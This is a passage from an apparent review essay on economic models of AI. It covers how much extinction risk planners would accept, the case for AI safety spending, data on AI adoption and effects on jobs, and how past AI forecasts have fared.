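The table gives this limit for a discount rate of 3 percent. The last column is a recalculation that uses a lower value of life.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a year of life worth six times annual consumption |
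|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certain extinction | anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The discount rate matters much less. At θ = 1.5, raising it from 0.2 to 5 percent moves the published limit only from about 0.08 to 0.28 percent.

Part of the steep drop in the published column comes from a choice of scale. The formula assigns zero utility both to being dead and to living with consumption equal to 1. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 on this scale. At θ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption.

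American safety policy implies a far lower value. Spreading its $10 million value of a life over 40 remaining years gives $250,000 a year, which Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, puts at about six times annual consumption. With this value, cautious planners still accept much less risk than bold ones, but they no longer insist on near-perfect safety.

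The pattern also appears in an earlier model by Jones, in which AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. In his August 2025 slides, the acceptable risk is 33 percent with logarithmic utility and 2 percent or less with higher risk aversion. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even a very cautious person would accept a risk of about 25 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and a selfish person doesn't care whether they die from cancer or AI.

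The planner's decision also depends on how long extinction is delayed. With θ at 1.5 and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The planner discounts the distant future so heavily that two centuries of wealth outweigh the loss of everything afterwards. If the danger instead grew steadily with consumption, the planner would never go ahead.

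Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much people would pay for safety if nobody can stop AI. Even with θ at 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With p₃ and p₄ at only 1 percent each, they would still give up at least 10 percent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

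These payments are for eliminating the risk completely, which may be impossible. The calculation also starts from the moment AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner link the 1 percent case to Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the danger negligible, but they illustrate his view with only a 0.5 percent chance of a takeover. Somebody with that view would pay far less today, before knowing whether a takeover will happen.

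### How much risk a dollar removes

Jones's curve for how spending reduces risk is a guess, but a simpler test doesn't need the curve. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 34,000. In his slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. On his baseline curve, though, that would lower the risk by only about 1 in 87,000.

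The curve may understate how much early spending would reduce the risk. It assumes that every extra billion removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, although researchers would presumably start with the most promising work. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020, so nobody has seen what the first $100 billion would do.

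Spending could also do harm. In a forum discussion of Jones's work, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), one commenter notes that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse.

The economist Joshua Gans objects in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that AI's economic value rules this out. Lashkari likewise notes that most safety proposals affect how fast AI develops. The cost of safety would then include lost growth, which Jones's spending model leaves out.

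A slowdown may also gain little time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula implying that if the resources available for AI research double every year, halving the share used delays any given advance by at most a year.

Jones admits that he can't give an exact figure, but he told Dave Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than 8 or 16 percent of GDP, because it requires only that some safety work, at a scale well above today's, reduces the risk by at least 1 in 34,000 per $100 billion spent.

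### Where the probabilities come from

The models take the probability of extinction as an input, so their results can't be evidence that the danger is real. The survey that Jones cites covered 2,778 AI researchers, but none of them has seen an AI catastrophe of this kind. Lashkari warns that question wording can sway such answers and that people often misjudge very small probabilities. He also quotes critics who say that people already worried about extinction funded the survey and worded its questions.

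Growiec and Prettner found no expert estimates for their four probabilities, so they made up illustrative values to match public statements, which range from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent. To avoid choosing between these, they calculate the highest risk a planner would tolerate, which readers can compare with their own estimates. Jones uses a range of risks. He told Gilson that even a 1 percent risk would justify large expenditures, but this is doubtful at the scale he proposes once the cost of his spending plan is corrected.

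Lashkari notes that a planner who distrusts every estimate of the probability might prepare for the worst plausible one, so not knowing the probability could raise spending rather than lower it.

Governments' behaviour suggests a lower value of life. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, puts American spending on asteroid defence at a generous $3 billion. She estimates that this spending reduced the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. That works out at about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model implies for the same horizon.

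People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may misjudge remote dangers. Each country can also hope that others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Chevalier nevertheless says Jones's central conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, seems "incontrovertible". Government spending on asteroid defence shows how hard it would be to raise the money for AI safety, but it doesn't determine how much governments ought to spend.

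### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You hardly believe him, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value even if the chance that he will deliver is minute. Critics say that arguments about extinction work the same way, with trillions of future people as the reward.

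Jones's argument doesn't depend on people in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also reject extreme sacrifices for the distant future, but they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The probabilities aren't unusually small, either. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that societies routinely insure against or prevent risks of one in a million.

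Bounded utility also gives some protection against Pascal's mugging, because it limits the value of any reward. If utility is unbounded, the mugging can even favour developing AI. At θ = 0.7, the prospect of endless growth has infinite value, so the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model accepts a 99 percent chance of extinction to get it.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) explains that a high risk of disaster doesn't by itself answer the objection, because the objection concerns the chance that a particular action prevents the disaster. Thornley thinks that chance is high enough for people who work on AI safety, since most of them are only a few personal contacts away from the people who run governments and AI companies.

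If each American life is valued at $10 million, a $10 million grant is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 340 million. Nobody could measure a change that small, so almost any project could be said to meet this standard. Safety research at least addresses the danger directly, while an economic model can reduce the risk only by changing what somebody decides. The case for spending on safety therefore doesn't automatically extend to funding more models.

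## The data that set the scenarios

An economic model can improve a decision only if its inputs are reasonably accurate. Many inputs to the model of Korinek and colleagues describe the pre-AI American labour market, which economists have measured for decades, but the inputs on AI and its effects on workers are newer and much weaker.

| Input | Main evidence | Mid-2026 value | 2030 value (modest / substantial / extreme) |
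|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | Ratings of tasks, Claude usage logs | 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.30 / 0.50 |
| Share of their instances done with AI | Census Bureau survey of firms | 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.60 |
| Log gain per instance | Field trials, AI companies' own experience | 0.30 / 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.30 / 0.45 / 0.80 |
| Automation share | Claude usage logs | same as in 2030 | 0.50 / 0.75 / 0.90 |
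| New human tasks per automated task | American history since 1947 | same as in 2030 | 0.50 / 0.25 / 0 |
| Weight on job searches outside one's own group | Household survey | same as in 2030 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.04 |

The 2030 values are all assumptions. In each of the first two rows, the scenarios share a starting value drawn from data, though the second row's value involves a good deal of judgement. In the other rows, the scenarios start from different values for the present.

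The starting values also have little effect on GDP in 2030, which depends almost entirely on the 2030 values. A different reading for 2026 would mostly change how much of the growth had already happened. Multiplying the first two starting values gives the share of the country's work that AI does in mid-2026, about 1.4 percent. By 2030 that share would have to triple in the modest scenario and grow about twentyfold in the extreme one.

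### Which tasks AI could do and which it does

Most studies of exposure start from O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up around 800 American occupations. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors had human annotators and the language model GPT-4 rate these tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would also require software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. (The five-group scale that Acemoglu and Arnon used comes from the same study.)

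These ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023. Companies have since built much of the extra software, so many tasks that scored 0.5 might now score 1. The cut-off is also crude, since a task that AI makes a third faster scores zero.

People may also not use AI for tasks it could do, for legal or practical reasons. For example, authorising drug refills got the full score, but Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude, the company's AI model, to do it. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), they propose a measure called observed exposure. They count a task as covered if a language model could speed it up and enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely count in full, and tasks they do with its help count half. If a clerk's job is 40 percent tasks handed over to Claude and 20 percent tasks done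 with its help, measured by working time, the occupation scores 50 percent.

Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent. Computer and mathematical occupations as a whole score 33 percent, although AI could speed up 94 percent of their tasks according to the 2023 ratings. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Korinek and colleagues report averages of 22 percent for cognitive occupations and 1 percent for other occupations, which gives 14 percent overall.

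That 14 percent is probably too low. It uses data from late 2025, covers one company's product, gives assisted tasks half weight and leaves out tasks that appear only rarely in the logs. It also weights workers equally, whereas the model weights tasks by pay, and the most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 percent more than those with no exposure.

For 2030, Korinek and colleagues switch from observed use to feasibility. Their three values correspond to the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of the 2023 ratings. By the more generous ratings, even the extreme scenario's 50 percent could come about if people started using AI for what it could already do in 2023.

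### Whose conversations the logs contain

Claude's users are unrepresentative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of conversations.

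To test how much the choice of conversation data matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt a version of observed exposure ten times, using data from different periods and products, including Microsoft's Copilot. They estimated how employment in exposed occupations had changed after 2022, using the same employment data and statistical method each time. With the earliest consumer data from Claude, a standard increase in exposure went with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. With the latest, the fall was 0.22 points. With data from Claude's enterprise customers, higher exposure went with higher employment.

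When Yin and Ogut adjusted the Claude data to match the occupations of the American workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate shrank by 42 percent but was still distinguishable from zero. Massenkoff and McCrory had partly validated their measure by showing that government forecasters expect slower job growth in exposed occupations. The adjustment reduced that link by 45 percent.

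This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the logs to rank occupations. It matters less for Korinek and colleagues' model, which needs only an average for each of its two groups. National surveys of workers also find that AI use is concentrated in cognitive occupations.

The logs can also miss automation. If a firm replaces its translators with another company's system, the translators' work disappears from Claude's logs instead of showing up as automation. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage data are better at capturing how AI helps its users than how it replaces workers.

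### From firms that use AI to work done with AI

The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census results for late 2025 with those of two other surveys. The table also includes the employment-weighted Census figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

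| Survey | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm does so | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% |

Allen attributes much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most, and they employ 56 percent of workers despite making up less than 1 percent of firms. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32 percent, which closes about a quarter of the gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as who responds and what they count as using AI. Executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI, while about a tenth of Census respondents don't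 know whether theirs does.

The wording of survey questions also affects the results a lot. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", which a manufacturer might have read as excluding its use in accounting. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and reported use in manufacturing rose by 159 percent. By 3 May 2026 the national figure for AI use had reached 19.8 percent, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

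Payment records avoid the wording problem but have others. JPMorganChase checked whether 4.6 million small businesses had paid for AI services. This method misses the use of free tools, and a firm that paid once in 2021 still counts as an adopter.

The model needs none of these percentages directly, because it counts instances of tasks instead of firms or workers. Korinek and colleagues get from one to the other as follows:

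1. They begin with the 18 percent of firms that use AI.
2. Weighting by employment gives 32 percent, since big firms do more of the country's work.
3. They lower this to 10 percent, because firms that have adopted AI use it for few tasks and only some instances of each.

The last step, from 32 percent to 10 percent, is a judgement. It implies that AI handles about 31 percent of the relevant instances at firms that use it (0.10 / 0.32). Bonney and colleagues find that 57 percent of these firms use AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions that the Census Bureau lists. If every firm that uses AI used it for all the relevant work in three equally large functions and for none elsewhere, the result would be 32 × 3/15, or about 6 percent. If the executives' 78 percent is right instead of the 32 percent, and AI still handles 31 percent of the relevant instances at these firms, the result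 is about 24 percent.

If each instance brought the substantial scenario's starting gain, this range of 6 to 24 percent would mean that AI has raised total factor productivity by about 0.2 to 0.7 percent so far. Even the larger increase would be very hard to see in national statistics.

### How much AI saves and whether it replaces the worker

The gain per instance starts at 0.30 in the modest scenario and 0.45 in the extreme one, so AI initially makes people 35 to 57 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for. Korinek and colleagues base this range on field trials and evidence from companies at the forefront of AI use. One source is a study of how AI is changing work at Anthropic, which is not a typical employer.

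An earlier estimate from Claude conversations put the gain much higher, at 1.6, which means work gets done about five times as fast. That seems high for whole jobs, because people tend to bring an AI the tasks it is good at, and a conversation doesn't show how long they later spend checking the answer. But if 1.6 were right, productivity in the substantial scenario would end up about 8 percent above the no-AI path instead of 3 percent, even with AI doing the same share of the country's work.

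The modest and substantial scenarios also assume smaller gains than the feasibility ratings imply, even in 2030. A task counts as feasible only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, which is a log gain of 0.69 or more. Only the extreme scenario, at 0.80, assumes a gain that large. The smaller gains in the other two would mean either that the raters were too optimistic or that people lose much of the saving to checking and corrections.

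For the automation share, Korinek and colleagues again use Anthropic's logs. About half of the conversations in the Claude chat app look like automation, meaning that the user hands over a task and Claude carries it out. For the API, through which companies build Claude into their own software, the figure is about three quarters. For the extreme scenario, they set the share at 90 percent, imagining a world in which AI agents do most of this work. Since the share is constant in the model, that scenario treats 90 percent of AI's work as already automated.

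A conversation that looks like automation may still be helping a worker do a task. For example, a lawyer who asks Claude for a complete letter, then spends twenty minutes rewriting it, is still doing part of the work. Bonney and colleagues find that 66 percent of firms with AI use it only to augment tasks, and that 2 percent of firms report job cuts because of it. These figures count firms rather than the amount of work automated, so a few large companies could still be automating a lot.

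Nobody has yet measured how many new human tasks AI creates, so Korinek and colleagues use historical estimates. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but that over the next thirty years only about one new task appeared for every two automated. The modest scenario continues the later trend. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which would be unprecedented in that record.

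### How easily workers change jobs

The data on job switching are much better, but they describe ordinary times. They come mainly from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. By matching people's answers from one month to the next, economists can see who lost a job, who found one and in which occupation. They have to remove false switches, which appear when an interviewer describes the same job slightly differently and the job gets a different code. The 17 percent weight on searches outside a worker's own group is based on these records.

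The data on vacancies come from a government survey of employers. Between 2010 and 2019, a typical vacancy lasted 26 working days, and employers filled about 65 percent of vacancies within a month.

No mass displacement of office workers occurred in that decade. The lower weights in the substantial and extreme scenarios are therefore assumptions, and so is the speed at which growing occupations advertise new jobs. Each month, they advertise a tenth of the extra jobs they need in the modest scenario and half in the extreme one. The faster rate makes unemployment in the extreme scenario lower than it would be at the modest scenario's rate.

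### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 American adults, which the polling company Morning Consult ran from 11 to 23 August 2026. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Four more questions covered how much people would use AI, whether it would work alone, how much time it saves and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs in new occupations.

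| Question | Median answer | Value in the model | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do by 2030 | 6 of 8 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Share of these tasks people will use it for | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of AI's work done without people | about half | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Time saved on a suitable task | about a third | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Time to find a job in a new occupation | about 8 months | 0.064 | 0.08 |

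To convert the first answer, Korinek and colleagues assume that an AI capable of all eight tasks could do 95 percent of cognitive work. An answer of six tasks out of eight then becomes 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44, where 0.62 is the cognitive share of employment. For time savings, they take the logarithm of the speed-up, so "about half the time" becomes 0.69. If the answer is that AI makes a task slower, they record zero, because people could choose not to use it.

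They then ran the model separately for each person who answered all five questions. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path in 2030 and unemployment of 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ranged from 3 to 19 percent above that path. According to Anthropic, about 10 percent of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario.

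The close match is partly a coincidence. The public expects AI to be able to do more than the substantial scenario assumes but to automate less of the work, and these differences roughly cancel out. The survey also didn't cover wage rigidity, the supply of capital, new tasks or how fast employers advertise, so Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values for these, which pulls the results towards that scenario.

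The conversion of the eight tasks is also shaky. The pollsters asked people in cognitive occupations what share of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030, and the median answer was 27 percent. The same group's answers about the eight tasks imply 71 percent. Using 27 percent would give a value of about 0.17, lower than in the modest scenario. The question about time savings was about today's AI, but the model uses the answer for 2030.

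Only 3,259 people contributed to the results for GDP and unemployment. Many of the others were randomly assigned questions about 2027 instead of 2030, and the model uses only the 2030 answers. If the split was even, about 60 percent of those asked about 2030 answered all five questions. The rest were unsure about something, so the results may overrepresent people with firm opinions.

These answers show what Americans expect, which matters for politics and perhaps for how people save or choose careers. Even with a bigger sample, they would not be evidence about AI itself. About 30 percent said AI saves no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent said it at least halves the time. The two groups can't both be describing the same technology accurately, though they may be describing different jobs.

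### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence on actual jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that appear in ADP's records for the whole period from January 2021 to June 2026. It uses the 2023 ratings to sort occupations into five groups by exposure, then compares employment in these groups by age. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision adds nearly a year of data.

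They find no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown as fast as in the others, 100 jobs there would have become 110 instead of 89, which is 19 percent fewer. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap.

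This gap has opened mostly because employers have hired fewer young people, not because they have dismissed more of them. Base pay has hardly diverged. In Korinek and colleagues' model, this pattern would suggest rigid wages, although ADP's figures leave out bonuses and pay in shares.

Massenkoff and McCrory find a similar but weaker pattern in the Current Population Survey. The rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations has fallen by about 14 percent since 2022, which is barely statistically significant. Unemployment in these occupations has not clearly risen, but their method could not detect a difference smaller than about one percentage point. In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises by only 1.6 points by 2030.

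Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and test several other explanations. In these tests, they compare the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the two groups.

- **Interest rates** rose sharply in 2022. Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to them leaves the difference at 18 points. But the measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on offices.
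- **A slump in technology hiring** followed the pandemic boom. The gap persists without technology firms or computer occupations.
- **Remote work** may make firms less willing to train beginners. Controlling for it leaves a difference of 15 to 17 points. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who use online profiles and job advertisements, find that remote work accounts for much more.
- **Education** matters most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and controlling for this halves the difference to 9 points. Graduates whose studies the pandemic disrupted may be less prepared, but AI may also be best at what universities teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect.
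- **Earlier trends** complicate the picture. Exposed jobs for young people boomed early in the pandemic, then declined. By November 2022 they were back at their earlier position relative to other jobs, and they have since fallen about 17 points below it.

The best evidence that AI has contributed to the fall in young workers' employment is that the fall is largest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Employment has not fallen in the same way where people mainly use Claude as an assistant. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the distinction between automating and assisting relies on Claude's logs, so Yin and Ogut's objections apply to it too.

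It is also unclear how far the 19 percent applies outside ADP's clients, who are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. The evidence for a fall in entry-level hiring is therefore stronger for white-collar industries than for the country as a whole, and it doesn't establish how much of the fall AI caused.

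### Missing data and private data

Exposure scores treat a job as the sum of its tasks. Suppose AI can do half the tasks of both a receptionist and an accountant. If someone still has to sit at the front desk all day, the firm keeps its receptionist, but it might reorganise its accounting so that one accountant does the work of two. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that in some jobs employment may change only once AI can do every task. To test this, economists would need to know how workers divide their time and which tasks the same person has to do. Yin and Ogut note that no representative source links workers' time to O*NET tasks.

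Data on prices and profits are also scarce. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and Allen calls for research on how many tokens customers buy and at what price. Without such figures, economists can't check the models' assumption that competition passes on the savings from AI.

Nearly all the data here, including the list of tasks, are American. Applying them to a poorer country could give badly wrong results even if people there did identical work, because wages there are lower. For example, software that reviews a contract for $64 replaces a lawyer who charges $100 but not one who charges $20.

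OpenAI and Microsoft have published studies of their own users, but the 14 percent starting value uses only Claude data. Anthropic decides which data to release and when, and Claude sorts the conversations into automation and assistance. For good privacy reasons, outsiders see only the totals, so they can't check the sorting. Changes in Anthropic's business also affect the data. Between the first and latest releases, Anthropic launched a programming tool, changed its prices at least twice and gained many enterprise customers. A rise in measured exposure could reflect any of these changes.

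ADP's records raise similar problems. The company can review studies to prevent the release of confidential information. It also hides employers' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't check whether the firms that hire fewer young people are the ones using AI.

Public agencies could in principle fill these gaps, but they are struggling to do so with their surveys. The Current Population Survey includes too few people to follow 22-year-olds in particular occupations. About 20,000 of the roughly 200,000 firms that the Census Bureau contacts answer each round of its survey. The survey's new question about AI is better than the old one, but the change makes it hard to compare 2026 with earlier years. In the American Community Survey, the bureau changed how it estimates immigration for 2024, and it advises researchers to avoid comparing totals across years, which a study of job losses has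 to do.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues would ideally have frequent employment records for everyone, including age and occupation. Until someone collects them, researchers can at least follow Yin and Ogut's advice to adjust usage data to match the workforce and check whether the result holds with another company's logs.

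## How the models are tested and where they have failed

Better data can improve a scenario's inputs, but even perfect data wouldn't show whether the scenario itself was right or wrong. A weather forecaster who often gives a 70 percent chance of rain can check whether it rained on about 70 percent of those days. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, so 2 percent growth in 2030 would not refute their extreme scenario.

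Before 2030, people can still check whether the assumptions are compatible, how far the results move when one input changes, whether the scenarios' opening months fit the data, and whether the modellers have named signs that would distinguish the scenarios.

### Checks that don't have to wait

Assumptions that look reasonable one at a time can contradict each other. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, gives an example. Some economists expect people to keep useful work because of comparative advantage, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him so that she can spend her time on legal work. The same economists often treat AI as capital that firms can copy at will. A firm could then run another copy to do the typing instead of taking an AI off other work. Because that copy may cost far less than any wage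 a person could live on, comparative advantage could still hold without protecting people's incomes.

In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, changing one input at a time has a modest effect on GDP. The GDP gain of 8.3 percent becomes 6.4 percent if capital is hard to add, 10 percent if the supply of capital is unlimited, and 7.7 percent if wages are very rigid. But over the same range of capital supply, the average wage goes from 1.6 percent below the no-AI path to 5.6 percent above it. We can therefore conclude from this scenario that output rises by roughly a tenth, but not whether the average worker gains. Testing one input at a time also misses the effect of changing several together. Making capital hard to add lowers workers' total income by about 1.4 percent of GDP, but changing three other inputs as well lowers it by 4.3 percent.

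In the model, AI does about 1.4 percent of the country's work in mid-2026. According to the figure the writer Benjamin Todd uses in his review of AI forecasts, workers were already using AI to help with 5.7 percent of their tasks at the end of 2025, which is more than the modest scenario allows for 2030. The two figures measure different things, since a task counts as assisted even if AI contributed only one paragraph of it. But if the true share is nearer the higher figure, either all three scenarios start too low or the gain per task is smaller than they assume.

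Korinek and colleagues say that the coming data "will tell us which scenario we are in", perhaps within a year or two. For comparison with that data, the table gives the share of the country's work that AI does in each scenario, according to their equations for the spread of AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
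| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At first, the level of AI's share of work does little to show which scenario is closest to reality. Estimates of today's share range from about 0.8 to 3.4 percent, depending on how the adoption surveys are read, and that range is wider than the gap between the scenarios at the start of 2027. Growth in the share, measured by a single, consistent survey, would be more informative. Between mid-2026 and the start of 2028, the share rises by about 60 percent in the modest scenario, almost triples in the substantial one and grows more than fivefold in the extreme one.

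According to the paper, almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, which is a little too strong for the extreme scenario. Putting the values for the start of 2028 into the model's production equations, and ignoring unemployment, gives GDP about 1, 3 and 8 percent above the no-AI path in the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios. In the extreme scenario, the economy would have to grow by about 6 or 7 percent during 2027, which would be obvious. The modest and substantial scenarios would still be hard to tell apart, because a recession or a change in immigration can easily move GDP by 2 percent.

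If 2027 turns out to be an ordinary year, a believer in the extreme scenario can still say that it will start a year later. One way to deal with this is to compare the pace of actual progress with the pace the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 story in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence. They estimated that overall progress on quantitative measures was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the 65 percent to about 75.

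The result depends somewhat on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them into categories gives 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo also helped write the story they were grading. Still, finding that events moved in the right direction but a third slower than predicted is much more useful than a verdict of right or wrong, and it was possible only because the story contained dates and numbers. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the story's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI itself, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it.

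### What forecasters got wrong

Modellers take their assumptions about AI partly from forecasts, which do have a track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions from roughly the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He used his own published predictions, surveys of AI researchers and a forecasting panel in which experts, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) answer the same questions.

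| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, median: about 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
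| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical forecaster underestimated the results by even more. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

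The comparison is informal, since Todd chose which predictions to revisit and gives company leaders a rule of thumb instead of a score. The misses also aren't independent. One unexpectedly good year for AI reasoning would produce most of the rows in the table, so they are closer to one or two surprises than to six. Some of the error was arithmetic. Todd says he had been treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test like a rise from 10 to 12, when it is a doubling, like a rise from 10 to 20.

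The errors went in both directions. Todd's own median forecast for the AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. *AI 2027* predicted faster change than occurred on most measures, but its revenue forecast was too low. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The most important result for economic models is that most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record suggests that modellers should lean towards higher values for what AI can do, but it is much less informative about how to turn those abilities into output. Even the extreme scenario has little effect on GDP before 2027, so a correct forecast of no large effects so far can't distinguish a good model from a bad one.

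Growth forecasts will take longer to score. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023, in which Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek predicted 2.8 points. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) finds forecasts from 0.1 to 30 points a year over the coming decade. Professional forecasters have had little practice predicting large changes in growth, since their long-run forecast of productivity growth has stayed between 1.3 and 2.5 percent for three decades, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026).

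### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked people how likely each was. It then asked for economic forecasts overall and for each scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public responded between October 2025 and February 2026.

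On average, the economists gave moderate AI progress a 47 percent chance and rapid progress 14 percent. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. The median economist expected annual GDP growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050 in that case, compared with 2.5 percent overall.

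| Median economist's forecast | Rapid progress, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
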